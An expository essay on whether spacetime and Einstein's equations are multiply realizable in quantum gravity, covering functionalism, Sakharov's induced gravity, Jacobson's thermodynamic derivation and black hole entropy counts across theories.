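Emilia Margoni and Daniele Oriti argue in *The emergence of spacetime* that functionalism gives physicists a useful list of what to recover but contributes little else. They point out that functionalism originally appealed to people who wanted the mind to be physical but not reducible to physics. In quantum gravity, however, almost everyone expects a reduction. If spacetime functionalism means that spacetime isn't reducible, it conflicts with the physics and is open to Hemmo and Shenker's argument that it lets in something non-physical. If it allows a reduction, it is close to "just another set of clothes" for one.

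They illustrate this with group field theory, which Oriti works on. Its basic entities are quantum tetrahedra, pyramids with four triangular faces that can be joined to form a space. To derive a universe from them, physicists assume that a vast number of tetrahedra have condensed into a single collective state, somewhat like atoms in a very cold gas. They then average over the tetrahedra and use a matter field as a clock. In simple models, the volume of the resulting universe changes relative to this clock as general relativity predicts, except near the beginning, where the universe bounces instead of starting from a singularity. This result comes entirely from approximation and averaging, and saying afterwards that the condensate plays the spacetime role doesn't explain why the averaging succeeds. Margoni and Oriti also regard the tetrahedra as building blocks of space, whereas Lam and Wüthrich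 suggest that functionalism should replace the picture of spacetime as built from parts.

The two sides agree about more than it seems, since Lam and Wüthrich already accept that multiple realizability is compatible with reduction. They claim that functionalism leaves nothing to be done once the physics is complete. In *Spacetime functionalism from a realist perspective* (Lam and Wüthrich 2020), they add that quantum gravity lacks the alternatives to functionalism that other theories allow. Someone who dislikes Albert's view of the wavefunction can assume from the start that quantum mechanics is about particles in ordinary space, and in general relativity one can simply believe in spacetime. If the true theory of quantum gravity has no spacetime, neither option is available, and they call functionalism "the realist's only hope". Margoni and Oriti are right that this doesn't help with the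 derivations, but it is an answer to someone who has seen them and still thinks that space is missing.

Margoni and Oriti also separate two things that people might mean by calling spacetime multiply realizable:

- **Rival theories.** Models in string theory, loop quantum gravity and causal set theory might each recover the spacetime of general relativity from different basic entities.
- **One theory.** Within a single approach, many microscopic models or configurations might give rise to the same large-scale spacetime.

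In the first sense, the realizers are mostly hypothetical, because at most one of several incompatible theories can be true of our world. The variety reflects what physicists don't know. The second sense resembles the case of fluids at their critical points. If the theory were true, the variety could be actual, because the microscopic arrangement would presumably differ from one region to another. Different microscopic models in group field theory have led to similar large-scale universes, but as with fluids, explaining this similarity requires something like the renormalization group.

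Margoni and Oriti add that, conversely, the same tetrahedra could settle into several different phases, as water molecules form ice or steam, and only some of these phases would contain anything like space. We therefore couldn't determine whether a world has a spacetime from a list of its basic entities alone.

### One theory, three formulations

Scalar-tensor gravity shows a different kind of variety within one theory. Theories of this type add a scalar field, a single number at each point, which changes the effective strength of gravity from place to place. Some models of dark energy and of the universe's early expansion are of this type. Physicists often rewrite these theories by multiplying the metric g by a factor F that depends on the scalar field, which gives a new metric g̃ = Fg. They call the original formulation the Jordan frame and the rewritten one the Einstein frame, though neither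 is an observer's frame of reference.

Ferreiro and colleagues count as spacetime the manifold, the metric by which matter conserves energy and momentum, and any other fields needed to construct that metric. This is the metric whose straightest paths dust follows in the derivation above. The answer then depends on the formulation:

| Formulation | Fields that play the spacetime role | Status of the scalar field | Motion of ordinary dust |
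|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan frame | g | neither spacetime nor matter | along the straightest paths of g |
| Einstein frame, first version | g̃ and the scalar field together | spacetime | along the straightest paths of g̃/F |
| Einstein frame, second version | g̃ | matter | the scalar field pushes it off the straightest paths of g̃ |

Since g̃/F equals g, the dust moves in the same way in every row. Light also follows the same paths in every formulation, because the interval between two events on a light ray is zero and remains zero when multiplied by F. Physicists generally expect all the formulations to predict the same observations. The two versions of the Einstein frame differ only in how they arrange the terms of the same equations.

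This makes scalar-tensor gravity a doubtful example of multiple realization. Margoni and Oriti had different microscopic models in mind, but this is one theory written in three notations. The case is closer to Lewis's two calculators, where the apparent variation depended on how one described the machines.

The example is still awkward for functionalists, because they want the role to pick out its occupant. Knox's test doesn't obviously settle which metric that is. Ordinary dust follows the straightest paths of g, but a pressureless fluid made of the scalar field alone would follow those of g̃. To know which paths are inertial, we first have to decide whether the scalar field is matter, and its status changes between the formulations. Rescaling alone doesn't create this ambiguity. We can rescale the metric in general relativity too, but there the extra factor never qualifies as matter, and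 the apparent force it produces is only an artifact of the rescaling.

Ferreiro and colleagues conclude that functionalism is consistent with their results but "does not give the complete story". They recommend giving up the assumption that every field must be either spacetime or matter. Unlike that classification, whether a field is gravitational does not depend on the formulation. If a gravitational field is defined as one whose equations involve matter only through the stress-energy tensor, both the metric and the scalar field are gravitational in all three formulations.

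## Gravity induced by quantum fields

Most work on spin networks and causal sets concerns what could play the role of the metric. Why the metric obeys Einstein's equations rather than others is a separate question. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed an answer in 1967. His proposal matters for multiple realizability because it derives the equations while leaving open which kinds of matter the world contains.

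### The stiffness of space

Physicists often derive the laws of a theory from an action, a number that the theory assigns to every possible history of a system. The histories that obey the laws are those whose action stays the same, to first order, under any small change. In general relativity, the main part of the action is the Einstein-Hilbert action, which adds up R, a number that measures the curvature at each point, over all of spacetime. Requiring this total to stay the same, to first order, under small changes to the metric gives Einstein's equations.

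In *Vacuum Quantum Fluctuations in Curved Space and the Theory of Gravitation*, Sakharov (1967) describes the effect of this action as a "metrical elasticity" of space, which resists bending much as a steel sheet does. He suggests that this stiffness comes from the quantum fields in space, just as a steel sheet's stiffness comes from the forces between its atoms.

Sakharov had a precedent in the work of Hendrik Casimir. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, in waves of every length. Two parallel metal plates limit which electromagnetic waves fit between them, and this changes the energy in a way that pulls the plates together. Curving space also changes which waves fit in it. He hypothesized that the resulting change in the fields' action is itself the Einstein-Hilbert action.

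### Two actions side by side

Visser (2002), in *Sakharov's induced gravity*, reconstructs the argument in modern terms. It starts with a Lorentzian manifold whose metric is "free to flap in the breeze", meaning that nobody has assumed any equations for it. The metric itself stays classical. One then puts quantum fields on the manifold and calculates their first quantum corrections, which physicists call one-loop corrections because in their diagrams each one involves a particle going round a closed loop. For a single scalar field with light particles, the calculation goes roughly like this:

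1. Add up the fluctuations of all the field's waves for a given metric. The sum is infinite, because waves can be arbitrarily short.
2. Rewrite the sum as an integral over a variable s. The quantity inside the integral is the amount of heat that would remain at its starting point after spreading through the manifold for a "time" s.
3. Start the integral at s = 1/κ², which leaves out waves much shorter than 1/κ. Here κ is the cut-off energy, in units where c and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) equal 1.
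4. When s is small, the heat has not gone far, so the amount depends only on the local geometry. It is (1/16π²s²) × (1 + Rs/6 + terms in s² and higher).
5. Integrate each term. The 1 gives something proportional to κ⁴, the R term something proportional to κ², and the s² term only a logarithm of κ.

Other fields have other numbers in place of 1 and 1/6. Call the totals over all the fields N₀ and N₁, where fermions (the particles of matter, such as electrons) count with an extra minus sign. Here are the corrections and the standard action for gravity:

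Quantum corrections: ∫ d⁴x √−g [ N₀κ⁴/64π² + (N₁κ²/32π²) R + … ]

Einstein's theory: ∫ d⁴x √−g [ −ρ + (1/16πG) R ]

In both, d⁴x √−g is a small volume of spacetime. The energy density of empty space, ρ, is another way of writing the cosmological constant, since Λ = 8πGρ. The dots stand for terms with the curvature squared, which general relativity lacks. Matching the other terms gives

|ρ| = |N₀|κ⁴/64π² and 1/G = N₁κ²/2π.

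(Visser writes the R term with a minus sign, so his total corresponding to N₁ has to be about −1.) Varying the metric in the corrections therefore gives Einstein's equations plus small extra terms, with the average energy and momentum of the quantum fields as the source.

### One cut-off, two constants

If N₁ is about 1, the measured strength of gravity requires a cut-off of about 3 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, two and a half times the Planck energy (the energy that corresponds to the Planck length). Sakharov's rougher estimate was 10²⁸, and he thought it natural that ordinary notions of space and causality should fail at about that energy. So a cut-off that physicists would have chosen anyway gives a plausible G.

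The same cut-off gives empty space an energy density of about 0.06 in Planck units. The observed value is about 10⁻¹²³, so the prediction is some 120 orders of magnitude too large. Lowering the cut-off to about a hundredth of an electronvolt would give the right vacuum energy, but gravity would then be more than 10⁶⁰ times too strong.

This error also undermines the derivation of the R term. With N₀ and N₁ both about 1, the vacuum energy would curve spacetime until R was about as large as κ², but the expansion in step 4 assumes that R is much smaller than κ². One must therefore remove the vacuum energy first, which Sakharov did by assuming that it is zero in flat space.

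Wolfgang Pauli had already looked for a reason in his lectures of 1950–51. Bosons, such as photons, and fermions contribute with opposite signs, so their contributions could cancel if their numbers and masses matched in the right way. Pauli thought it "rather improbable" that they did. Supersymmetric theories, which pair every boson with a fermion, satisfy his conditions if the partners have equal masses, but nobody has found such partners.

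Other physicists face this problem too. Visser points out that even if one treats the vacuum energy as an adjustable constant, the known particle masses shift it by amounts over fifty orders of magnitude larger than the observed value. But they can adjust G and ρ separately, whereas Sakharov wanted both to come from the same fluctuations.

### What the fields decide

The form of the equations doesn't depend on which fields there are. The corrections can't depend on a choice of coordinates, and apart from a constant, R is the simplest measure of curvature that doesn't. Any expansion in powers of the curvature therefore starts with the same two terms. The fields determine only the numbers in front of them, as these values from Visser illustrate:

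| Field | Contribution to N₀ | Contribution to N₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, such as one component of the Higgs field | 1 | 1/6 |
| Electron and its antiparticle | −4 | 1/3 |
| Massless force carrier, such as the photon | 2 | −2/3 |
| Massive force carrier, such as the Z boson | 3 | −1/2 |

*Emergent Einstein Universe under Deconstruction* (2009) gives the same values for N₁ in the three massive cases.

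Even the sign of G depends on the fields. The known particles are four Higgs components, 45 fermion fields that each contribute half as much as the electron's, and 12 force carriers, which can be treated as massless if all four Higgs components are counted. Their total contribution is (4 + 45 − 48)/6, or 1/6. One more force carrier would make it −1/2, and gravity would be repulsive. A scalar field can also interact directly with the curvature, which changes its contribution from 1/6 to any other number. So quantum fields automatically produce equations of Einstein's form, but not necessarily attractive gravity.

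The curvature-squared terms also depend on the fields and would change the force of gravity at very short distances. Visser expects their coefficients to be about 1, but tests of gravity at around a millimetre rule out only values above about 10⁶⁴. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the fields from measuring gravity beyond the value of G.

Induced gravity is more like viscosity than like a critical exponent, because each set of fields gives the same equations with its own constants, just as water and molasses obey the same fluid equations with different viscosities. Jaksland (2020), in *The multiple realizability of general relativity in quantum gravity*, uses the case to argue that a theory can recover Einstein's equations while being wrong about the microstructure. But it isn't obvious that different sets of fields are different realizers in the sense that Polger and Shapiro require.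 Every field contributes in the same way, through the effect of curvature on its fluctuations, so swapping one set for another may be like making a corkscrew from aluminium instead of steel. Our world also has only one set of fields, even if we don't know all of them, so the alternatives are merely possible.

The case for multiple realizability is stronger at the level below the quantum fields. Strings, a lattice or something nobody has thought of might each produce a smooth manifold with quantum fields on it. Visser concludes that the difficult step for any candidate theory of quantum gravity is getting a large, nearly flat Lorentzian manifold, not deriving the inverse square law.

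### Two assumptions

Sakharov's result depends on the first quantum corrections being the whole story. A theory may already have a gravitational constant G₀ before anyone calculates corrections, which physicists call a bare constant, and the full formula is then

1/G = 1/G₀ + N₁κ²/2π.

Sakharov sets 1/G₀ to zero, though the calculation does not require this. *Induced non-local cosmology* (2023), for example, considers treating an induced effect as a correction to an Einstein-Hilbert term already present. Further corrections from diagrams with more loops could matter near the cut-off.

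Valeri Frolov and Dmitri Fursaev avoided an arbitrary cut-off by choosing the fields so that everything in N₁ that multiplies κ² cancels. This leaves a finite G that depends on the particles' masses. According to *Sakharov's induced gravity and the Poincaré gauge theory* (2018), this requires finely tuned fields with masses near the Planck mass, and quantum gravity should already be important at that scale. None of this affects the form of the equations. If there is a bare constant, we still get Einstein's equations, but the fields explain only part of gravity's strength.

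The other assumption is that the manifold and its metric are already given, so Sakharov explains how a metric behaves but not why there is one. Jaksland replies that string theorists also assume a Lorentzian manifold when they derive Einstein's equations, so the assumption is not a weakness particular to induced gravity. The metric must also be free to vary in every way. A symmetric four-by-four metric has ten independent components, so varying it gives ten equations. In some models based on fluids, a single scalar field fixes the whole metric, and varying that field gives only one equation. *Emergent spacetimes* (2007) concludes that such models lead to only Einstein-like equations, even though the R term appears.

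### The Weinberg-Witten theorem

A theorem that Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten proved in 1980 seems to rule out building gravity from ordinary particles in flat spacetime. It applies to any theory whose stress-energy tensor is conserved and Lorentz-covariant, meaning that observers in relative motion can convert between their descriptions of it by the rules of special relativity. In such a theory, no massless particle of spin 2 can carry any of the energy or momentum that the tensor describes. The graviton, the particle that gravitational waves should consist of, is massless and has spin 2, but it would have to carry energy because gravitational waves do.

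The proof considers the tensor's value for a graviton that changes from one momentum to another, in a frame where the two momenta are opposite. Because of the graviton's spin, a rotation by an angle θ about the line of motion changes the phase of this value by 4θ. But no component of the tensor can change phase by more than 2θ, so the value must be zero. It must then remain zero in the limit where the two momenta become equal, although in that limit it should give the graviton's own energy and momentum, which are not zero.

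General relativity is exempt because it has no such tensor for gravity. Jenkins (2009) notes in *Constraints on emergent gravity* that free fall can always make the gravitational field vanish locally, so the field's energy has no definite location.

Jaksland mentions the Weinberg–Witten theorem as a serious difficulty for induced gravity, but this seems too pessimistic about Sakharov's version. *Analogue Gravity* quotes Weinberg and Witten as saying that their theorem doesn't apply when the metric is basic and quantum corrections supply only its action. Sakharov's version avoids the theorem because it assumes a metric, which one might have wanted to explain.

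More ambitious theories can avoid the theorem by violating one of its conditions. In *Composite Gravitons from Metric-Independent Quantum Field Theories* (2019), the basic fields don't need a metric, so the theory has no stress-energy tensor of the required kind, and a massless composite graviton appears without contradicting the theorem. *Toward a mechanism for the emergence of gravity* (2021) likewise concludes that the theorem identifies a peculiarity of gravity but doesn't rule out emergent gravity.

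### Carlip's challenges

In *Challenges for Emergent Gravity*, Carlip (2012) doesn't count Sakharov's gravity as emergent, because he reserves the word for models in which the metric isn't a fundamental field. He adds that induced gravity is barely distinguishable from general relativity. A low-energy theory includes every term that the symmetries allow, so nobody can tell from the R term whether fluctuations produced it or it was there from the start. This is a good objection to the claim that Sakharov discovered where gravity comes from. But it supports multiple realizability, because if the equations look the same whatever their origin, they are poor evidence about that origin.

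Carlip's main challenges are to models that try to produce the metric as well.

Many of these models start from a medium whose waves play the part of light and matter. The medium must be undetectable, because experiments have found no sign of a preferred state of rest. Waves of a single type in a fluid can behave as if they obeyed special relativity, with the speed of sound in place of the speed of light. But waves of different types usually travel at different speeds, as the two types of sound wave in a solid do. One can impose a symmetry that makes the speeds equal, though Carlip finds this artificial. In some models the speeds converge at low energies, but so slowly that meeting the experimental limits requires enormous initial energies or fine tuning.

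Gravity must also act equally on everything. Models built from a medium tend to produce several gravitons, which might affect different particles differently. Carlip himself supplies much of the reply, pointing to Weinberg's proof that a massless spin-2 particle that obeys special relativity must, if it interacts at all, interact equally strongly with all forms of energy. So the equivalence principle may follow from Lorentz invariance, provided a model yields just one such particle.

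It is harder to reproduce general relativity's lack of a fixed background, and an approximate match isn't enough. If the symmetry behind this feature is only approximate, the graviton can acquire a small mass. In the simplest version of the theory, the predictions for the solar system are then wrong however small the mass is, because an extra component of the field keeps contributing. Arkady Vainshtein suggested that this calculation fails because it assumes that gravity is weak, and that the full theory suppresses the extra component's effects. Physicists have confirmed this for particular models, but one can then no longer use the usual weak-field approximation to recover Newton's theory.

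Linnemann and Visser (2017), in *Hints towards the Emergent Nature of Gravity*, complain that Carlip discusses the obstacles to emergent gravity but none of the reasons to suspect it. They argue that some features of gravity remain mysterious if the metric is fundamental but are easy to explain if it isn't.

Carlip also asks what fixes the medium. A model of gravitons in flat spacetime has to assume a flat background, but since Einstein we have known that a theory should explain flatness. Carlip allows that nature may simply be like that, but he thinks this answer goes against the spirit of looking for something deeper than general relativity. Models that start without spacetime, as in group field theory, avoid the question, but when Carlip wrote, very few of them could describe how matter interacts with gravity.

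## Einstein's equations from heat and horizon area

Sakharov started from quantum fluctuations and an action. In *Thermodynamics of Spacetime* (1995), Ted Jacobson instead derived Einstein's equations from heat, temperature and entropy. Like Sakharov, he assumed a Lorentzian manifold but no equations for its metric. He also assumed that horizons have a temperature and that their entropy is proportional to their area.

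### Horizons without black holes

A horizon is a boundary that no signal from the far side can cross to reach a given observer. Black holes have one, and so does anyone who never stops accelerating. Suppose a rocket accelerates forever at 9.8 m/s², so that its crew feel their usual weight. A flash of light emitted at launch from more than about a light year behind the rocket will never catch up with it. The boundary of the region that the crew can never see is called a Rindler horizon, and someone drifting through it would notice nothing.

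William Unruh showed in 1976 that the crew would also find empty space slightly warm. To an accelerating observer, the fluctuations of quantum fields in empty space look like thermal radiation at the temperature

T = ħa/2πck

where a is the acceleration and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For the rocket, this is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ K. To find space at 1 K, the crew would have to accelerate at about 2.5 × 10²⁰ m/s². The effect has nothing to do with gravity, since Unruh's calculation works in flat spacetime.

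### From heat to curvature

Jacobson's derivation has seven steps. The formulas use units in which c and k equal 1.

1. **Choose a horizon.** Take any event and a tiny patch of surface through it. Trace the light rays that reach the patch at right angles from one side back into the past. They form a small piece of Rindler horizon. Choose the patch so that the rays are neither spreading nor converging when they arrive, which Jacobson treats as a kind of local equilibrium.
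2. **Give it a temperature.** A small enough region is nearly flat, so Unruh's result applies and T = ħκ/2π, where κ is the observer's acceleration.
3. **Count energy as heat.** In thermodynamics, heat is energy that flows into motions too small to observe. Energy that crosses a horizon also disappears from view, so Jacobson counts it as heat: δQ = −κ ∫ λ T_ab kᵃkᵇ dλ dA. Here T_ab is the stress-energy tensor, k points along the rays, λ measures position along them and reaches zero at the patch, and dA is a small area.
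4. **Assume the area law.** The change in entropy is dS = η δA, where η is an unknown constant.
5. **Work out the change in area.** If θ is the rate at which the rays spread, geometry alone gives dθ/dλ = −θ²/2 − σ² − R_ab kᵃkᵇ. The term σ describes distortion of the bundle, and R_ab, the Ricci tensor, is the part of the curvature that makes neighbouring rays converge. Close to the patch, θ² and σ² are negligible, so δA = −∫ λ R_ab kᵃkᵇ dλ dA.
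6. **Require δQ = T dS.** The acceleration κ cancels. The two sides can match for every horizon through every event only if T_ab kᵃkᵇ = (ħη/2π) R_ab kᵃkᵇ for every direction in which light can travel.
7. **Add energy conservation.** The metric gives zero in all those directions, so the last step allows an unknown multiple of it: (2π/ħη) T_ab = R_ab + f g_ab. Local conservation of energy and momentum then forces f to be −R/2 + Λ, where Λ is a constant.

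The result is

R_ab − ½R g_ab + Λ g_ab = (2π/ħη) T_ab

The first two terms make up the Einstein tensor G_ab, so these are Einstein's equations with G = 1/(4ħη). The measured strength of gravity corresponds to an entropy of about 10⁶⁹k per square metre of horizon.

Matter bends light rays towards each other. If a bundle of rays is neither spreading nor converging when it reaches the patch, it must have been spreading before, so its cross-section has grown. The more energy crosses the horizon, the more the area grows. For the rocket's horizon, each joule adds about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ square metres. Planck's constant cancels out of this figure because the temperature is proportional to ħ and the entropy per unit area to 1/ħ, so quantum effects can lead to an equation that doesn't contain ħ.

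The vacuum energy that spoiled Sakharov's estimate causes less trouble here because its stress-energy is a multiple of the metric, so it carries no heat across a horizon. But the derivation doesn't explain the value of Λ either, which Jacobson says remains "as enigmatic as ever". *Thermodynamics of Spacetime and Unimodular Relativity* argues that the thermodynamic relation yields only the trace-free part of Einstein's equations, or nine of the ten. The tenth depends on energy conservation, which Jacobson adds separately.

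### Why an equation of state?

Jacobson compares the derivation to a way of finding the pressure of a gas. Each of N molecules that hardly interact can be anywhere in a volume V, so the number of arrangements is proportional to Vᴺ and the entropy contains the term Nk ln V. If the gas expands slightly at constant energy, the heat it takes in is p dV, where p is the pressure. Setting this equal to T dS gives p dV = NkT dV/V, or pV = NkT. This is the gas's equation of state, a relation between its large-scale properties in equilibrium. It follows from how the gas's entropy depends on volume, just as Einstein's equations follow from how entropy depends on horizon area.

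Jacobson suspects that applying quantum theory directly to Einstein's equations may be no more appropriate than treating sound in air as a basic quantum field. Sound is a travelling change in density, produced by collisions between molecules. He also expects Einstein's equations to fail for gravitational waves of very high frequency or amplitude, much as the usual equation for sound fails when the air has no time to settle into local equilibrium.

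Jaksland uses this derivation, like Sakharov's, to argue that general relativity is multiply realizable. Thermodynamics applies to almost anything that can reach equilibrium, which is why engineers used it successfully for decades before anyone understood molecules. If Einstein's equations are thermodynamic, many kinds of microstructure should be able to produce them.

The inference also requires that very different microstructures share an entropy proportional to area, which Jaksland recognizes as the assumption most likely to be restrictive. It isn't enough for them all to have heat, temperature and entropy, because the laws of thermodynamics apply to everything, while an equation of state applies only to some systems. Helium and nitrogen both obey pV = NkT when they are dilute, because their molecules rarely interact. Dense steam doesn't, because its pressure depends on how strongly water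 molecules attract one another.

The derivation also doesn't prove that anything lies beneath the metric. In *Spacetime thermodynamics without hidden degrees of freedom* (2014), Chirco and colleagues show that Jacobson's result is consistent with a simpler picture, in which the entropy measures entanglement between neighbouring regions of spacetime and no unknown constituents are needed. Since entanglement could account for the entropy, the derivation is poor evidence for such constituents, just as a gas law would be poor evidence for molecules if something else could account for the gas's entropy.

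### Does the area law presuppose gravity?

Physicists learned the area law from black holes. In 1973 James Bardeen, Brandon Carter and Stephen Hawking derived several laws of black holes from Einstein's equations. One of them relates a change in a black hole's mass M to a change in the area A of its horizon:

δM = (κ/8πG) δA + terms for rotation and charge

This resembles dE = T dS, with the surface gravity κ, roughly the pull of gravity at the horizon, in place of temperature. Hawking had also proved that the area never decreases, provided that matter behaves normally, and Jacob Bekenstein had proposed that it is a measure of entropy. In 1974 Hawking calculated that black holes radiate at the temperature ħκ/2π, which makes the entropy

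S = A/4ħG

A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K and an entropy of about 10⁷⁷k.

Black holes are solutions of Einstein's equations, so using their entropy to derive those equations seems circular, as *More on spacetime thermodynamics in the light of Weyl transformations* (2019) points out. Jacobson was aware of this problem and did not rely on the holographic hypothesis that a region's state is fully specified on its boundary, because its main support came from black holes. He instead based the area law on entanglement across the horizon, which would be proportional to area in any spacetime with a shortest length. Jaksland adds that some later derivations don't assume the area law.

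Even without those replies, the argument isn't logically circular, because none of the seven steps assumes Einstein's equations. But someone who believes the area law only because of general relativity learns from the argument that the two go together, not that entropy is more fundamental. Jacobson and Renaud Parentani, quoted in *Raumzeitkonzeptionen in der Quantengravitation* (2011), find it hard to resist the conclusion that horizon entropy is "a more primitive concept than the classical Einstein equation", but that conclusion needs independent support for the area law.

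The temperature is better supported than the entropy, which depends on the equations the metric obeys. Dougherty and Callender, two philosophers of physics, cite Visser's argument that any theory of gravity with a Lorentzian metric predicts Hawking radiation, whatever those equations are.

### Are black holes really hot?

Dougherty and Callender (2016), in *Black Hole Thermodynamics*, doubt that the laws of black holes are more than a formal analogy with thermodynamics. They compare them to a programme in economics. Irving Fisher, whose adviser was the thermodynamics pioneer J. Willard Gibbs, looked for parallels between markets and heat in 1892, but most economists have since given up the search. Their main objections are these:

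- Thermodynamics needs a relation of being in equilibrium with something else. One iron bar can be in equilibrium with another, but they can't see what it would mean for one black hole to be in equilibrium with another.
- Two identical cups of tea have the same temperature as one. If you double the mass of a black hole, its temperature halves.
- It is unclear what has the entropy. An event horizon depends on everything that will ever happen, so you could be crossing one now without any local sign of it. Locally defined horizons mostly depend on how one slices spacetime into moments.
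- Bekenstein argued that entropy goes missing when a body falls in, because nobody outside can learn about its internal state. But a steam engine is just as efficient whoever is looking, and anyone could jump in and check.

Wallace (2017) argues in *The case for black hole thermodynamics, Part I* that Hawking radiation answers the first objection. If two distant black holes share a large box, radiation fills it and carries heat from the hotter hole to the colder one. At equal temperatures, no net heat flows. One could also lower a small box on a rope towards one black hole, let it fill with radiation, haul it up and empty it near the other. Operating between a hotter hole at temperature T₁ and a colder one at T₂, this engine has efficiency 1 − T₂/T₁, the same limit that applies to a steam engine.

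On the second objection, Wallace points out that temperature and size are linked in any body held together by its own gravity, including a dense enough ball of radiation. Black holes get hotter as they lose energy, so their equilibrium with a surrounding box is unstable if the box is very large. But for a hole with the mass of the Sun, a box the size of the observable universe would be small enough for a stable equilibrium. On the third objection, he notes that nearly all definitions of the horizon agree for a black hole that has settled down, and thermodynamics is mainly about systems in that state. Finally, he thinks Bekenstein's reasoning about information no longer matters, since the case can now rest on the results it inspired.

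Wallace seems right about equilibrium, because Dougherty and Callender mention Hawking radiation but don't consider the thermal contact it makes possible. His case is still theoretical, since nobody has observed a black hole's radiation and he accepts that there is little prospect of doing so. It also doesn't cover everything Jacobson needs, because Wallace defends the entropy of black holes that have settled down, whereas Jacobson assigns an entropy to every small piece of horizon through every event, including the horizon behind the rocket. Jaksland relies on the close relation between the two kinds of horizon, which makes the extension plausible but doesn't establish it.

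### Other entropies give other theories

Jacobson's seven steps would lead to different field equations if the entropy were different. Some rivals of general relativity, called f(R) theories, replace R in the Einstein-Hilbert action with a more complicated function of R. If the entropy per unit area is a polynomial in R, requiring that δQ = T dS gives the equations of an f(R) theory.

The extension is less tidy than the original. When the entropy per unit area varies from place to place, a horizon with no change in area can still change its entropy, so the local equilibrium in the first step no longer holds. *Gravity as a thermodynamic phenomenon* (2017) describes how physicists recover the f(R) equations by adding entropy produced inside the system, as happens when a gas expands freely into a vacuum:

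dS = δQ/T + d_iS

where d_iS is the extra entropy. *Thermodynamics of Spacetime and Unimodular Relativity* disputes that the extra term is needed to conserve energy.

Thermodynamics yields Einstein's equations only with a particular choice of entropy, much as the behavior of a dense gas depends on its molecules. In 1993 Robert Wald showed that in any theory where coordinates have no physical meaning, the action determines the entropy of stationary black holes. For the Einstein-Hilbert action, that entropy is A/4ħG. Jacobson guessed that the same link holds for local horizons, so that every usable entropy comes from some action. If so, the area law and Einstein's equations contain nearly the same information, and the claim that many microstructures share the area law is nearly equivalent to the claim that they share Einstein's equations.

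### Many ways of counting to the same number

If the entropy S of a black hole measures the number of its microscopic arrangements, as entropy does elsewhere, the hole should have about e^S possible states (with k = 1), and a theory of quantum gravity should describe them. Several theories do, and they give the same number of states but describe the states differently.

Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa produced the first successful count in string theory in 1996. Carlip (2008), in *Black Hole Entropy and the Problem of Universality*, summarizes the method roughly as follows:

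1. Start with a black hole that has the largest charges its mass allows, in a theory with supersymmetry.
2. Write the area of its horizon in terms of the charges.
3. Imagine turning down the strength of gravity until the hole becomes a loose collection of strings and D-branes, which are surfaces on which strings can end.
4. Count the states of this collection that have the same charges.
5. Use supersymmetry to argue that the number stays the same when gravity is strong again.
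6. Compare the two results.

For a well-known black hole with three charges in five dimensions, the horizon area and a count that doesn't use the area both give S = 2π√(Q₁Q₅n), where Q₁, Q₅ and n are whole numbers that measure the charges. But each new type of black hole needs a new calculation, and the factor of a quarter is harder to derive for black holes far from their maximum charge.

Loop quantum gravity does the opposite and starts with area. Each link of a spin network that crosses the horizon adds an area of 8πγ√(j(j+1)) in Planck units, where j is the number labeling the link and γ is a constant that the theory doesn't fix. Suppose, for simplicity, that every link has j = ½ and two possible states. The entropy is then ln 2 per link, or A ln 2/(4π√3 γ) for a horizon of area A. This equals A/4 only if γ = 0.127. The full count, which allows other values of j, requires γ = 0.2375.

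So the theory predicts that entropy is proportional to area, but physicists adjust γ to get the factor of one quarter. Carlip's 2014 review, also titled *Black Hole Thermodynamics*, notes that the same value of γ then gives the right entropy for charged, rotating and distorted black holes too. However, a variant of the count needs a different γ, and nobody understands why γ should have either value. Carlip (2007) notes in *Symmetries, Horizons, and Black Hole Entropy* that the method also relies on special features of four-dimensional spacetime.

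The table adds two more approaches from the 2014 review.

| Approach | What physicists count | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | states of strings and D-branes | A/4 | mostly holes near their maximum charge |
| Loop quantum gravity | spin networks with links through the horizon | proportional to A | γ adjusted to give the quarter |
| Induced gravity | states of the heavy fields that generate the Einstein-Hilbert action | A/4 | fields specially chosen to make G finite |
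| Causal sets | causal links that cross the horizon | roughly the right size | no exact calculation yet |

Carlip mentions a cynical explanation for the agreement, that only theories with the right result get published, but thinks it doesn't explain why any such theory works at all. It is least convincing for the string count, which had no constant to adjust. Wald's result gives a better reason to find the agreement unsurprising. Corbeel and De Haro (2026), in *Black Holes are about Quantum Information*, remark that agreement with the area law is perhaps not entirely unexpected, given that the gravitational action fixes the entropy. A theory that recovers Einstein's equations and has a sensible statistical mechanics ought to arrive at A/4. But that doesn't explain why such different sets of states give the same count, which is a version of Fodor's puzzle.

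### Carlip's explanation

Carlip looks for something that fixes the number of states without depending on what they are. He finds it in two-dimensional conformal field theories, quantum theories with one dimension of space, one of time and no built-in scale. John Cardy showed in 1986 that, at high energies, the number of states in almost any such theory depends on little more than two quantities:

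S ≈ 2π√(CΔ/6)

The central charge C roughly measures the number of fields, and Δ is a kind of energy. Waves travelling in each direction make one such contribution.

The formula works exactly for a non-rotating black hole in two dimensions of space with a negative cosmological constant. If the hole has radius r and the cosmological constant sets a length ℓ, general relativity gives C = 3ℓ/2G and Δ = r²/16Gℓ (with ħ = 1). Each direction contributes 2πr/8G to the entropy, for a total of 2πr/4G, which is a quarter of the horizon's circumference divided by G. The length ℓ cancels, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what the states are.

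Real black holes have more than two dimensions, but Carlip argues that they are nearly two-dimensional close to the horizon. Signals from there are so stretched when they reach a distant observer that particle masses and motion along the horizon become negligible. Only time and distance from the horizon still matter, and the physics has no characteristic scale. Carlip requires the quantum theory to contain a horizon and then applies Cardy's formula. His 2008 calculation gives the right entropy except for an extra factor of 2π, which he attributes to counting states at all times instead of at a single time. In 2014 he still called the approach work in progress.

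If the argument succeeds, symmetry near the horizon would explain why microscopic details don't affect a black hole's entropy, much as dimension and symmetry explain why they don't affect the critical exponent in xenon and magnets. The parallel is limited because experimenters have measured the exponent in both xenon and magnets, but nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. The sets of microscopic states proposed for black holes also belong to rival theories.

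It is also possible that the different approaches aren't rivals. According to Corbeel and De Haro, Wallace finds it wildly implausible that they agree by coincidence, and concludes that they are partial descriptions of one consistent theory. The area law would then have a single realizer that physicists have described in several ways, and the agreement would be no evidence of multiple realization. *Effective Conformal Descriptions of Black Hole Entropy* (2012) allows that this may be true of the various string theory counts, which physicists presume to be equivalent, but notes that other counts seem quite different.

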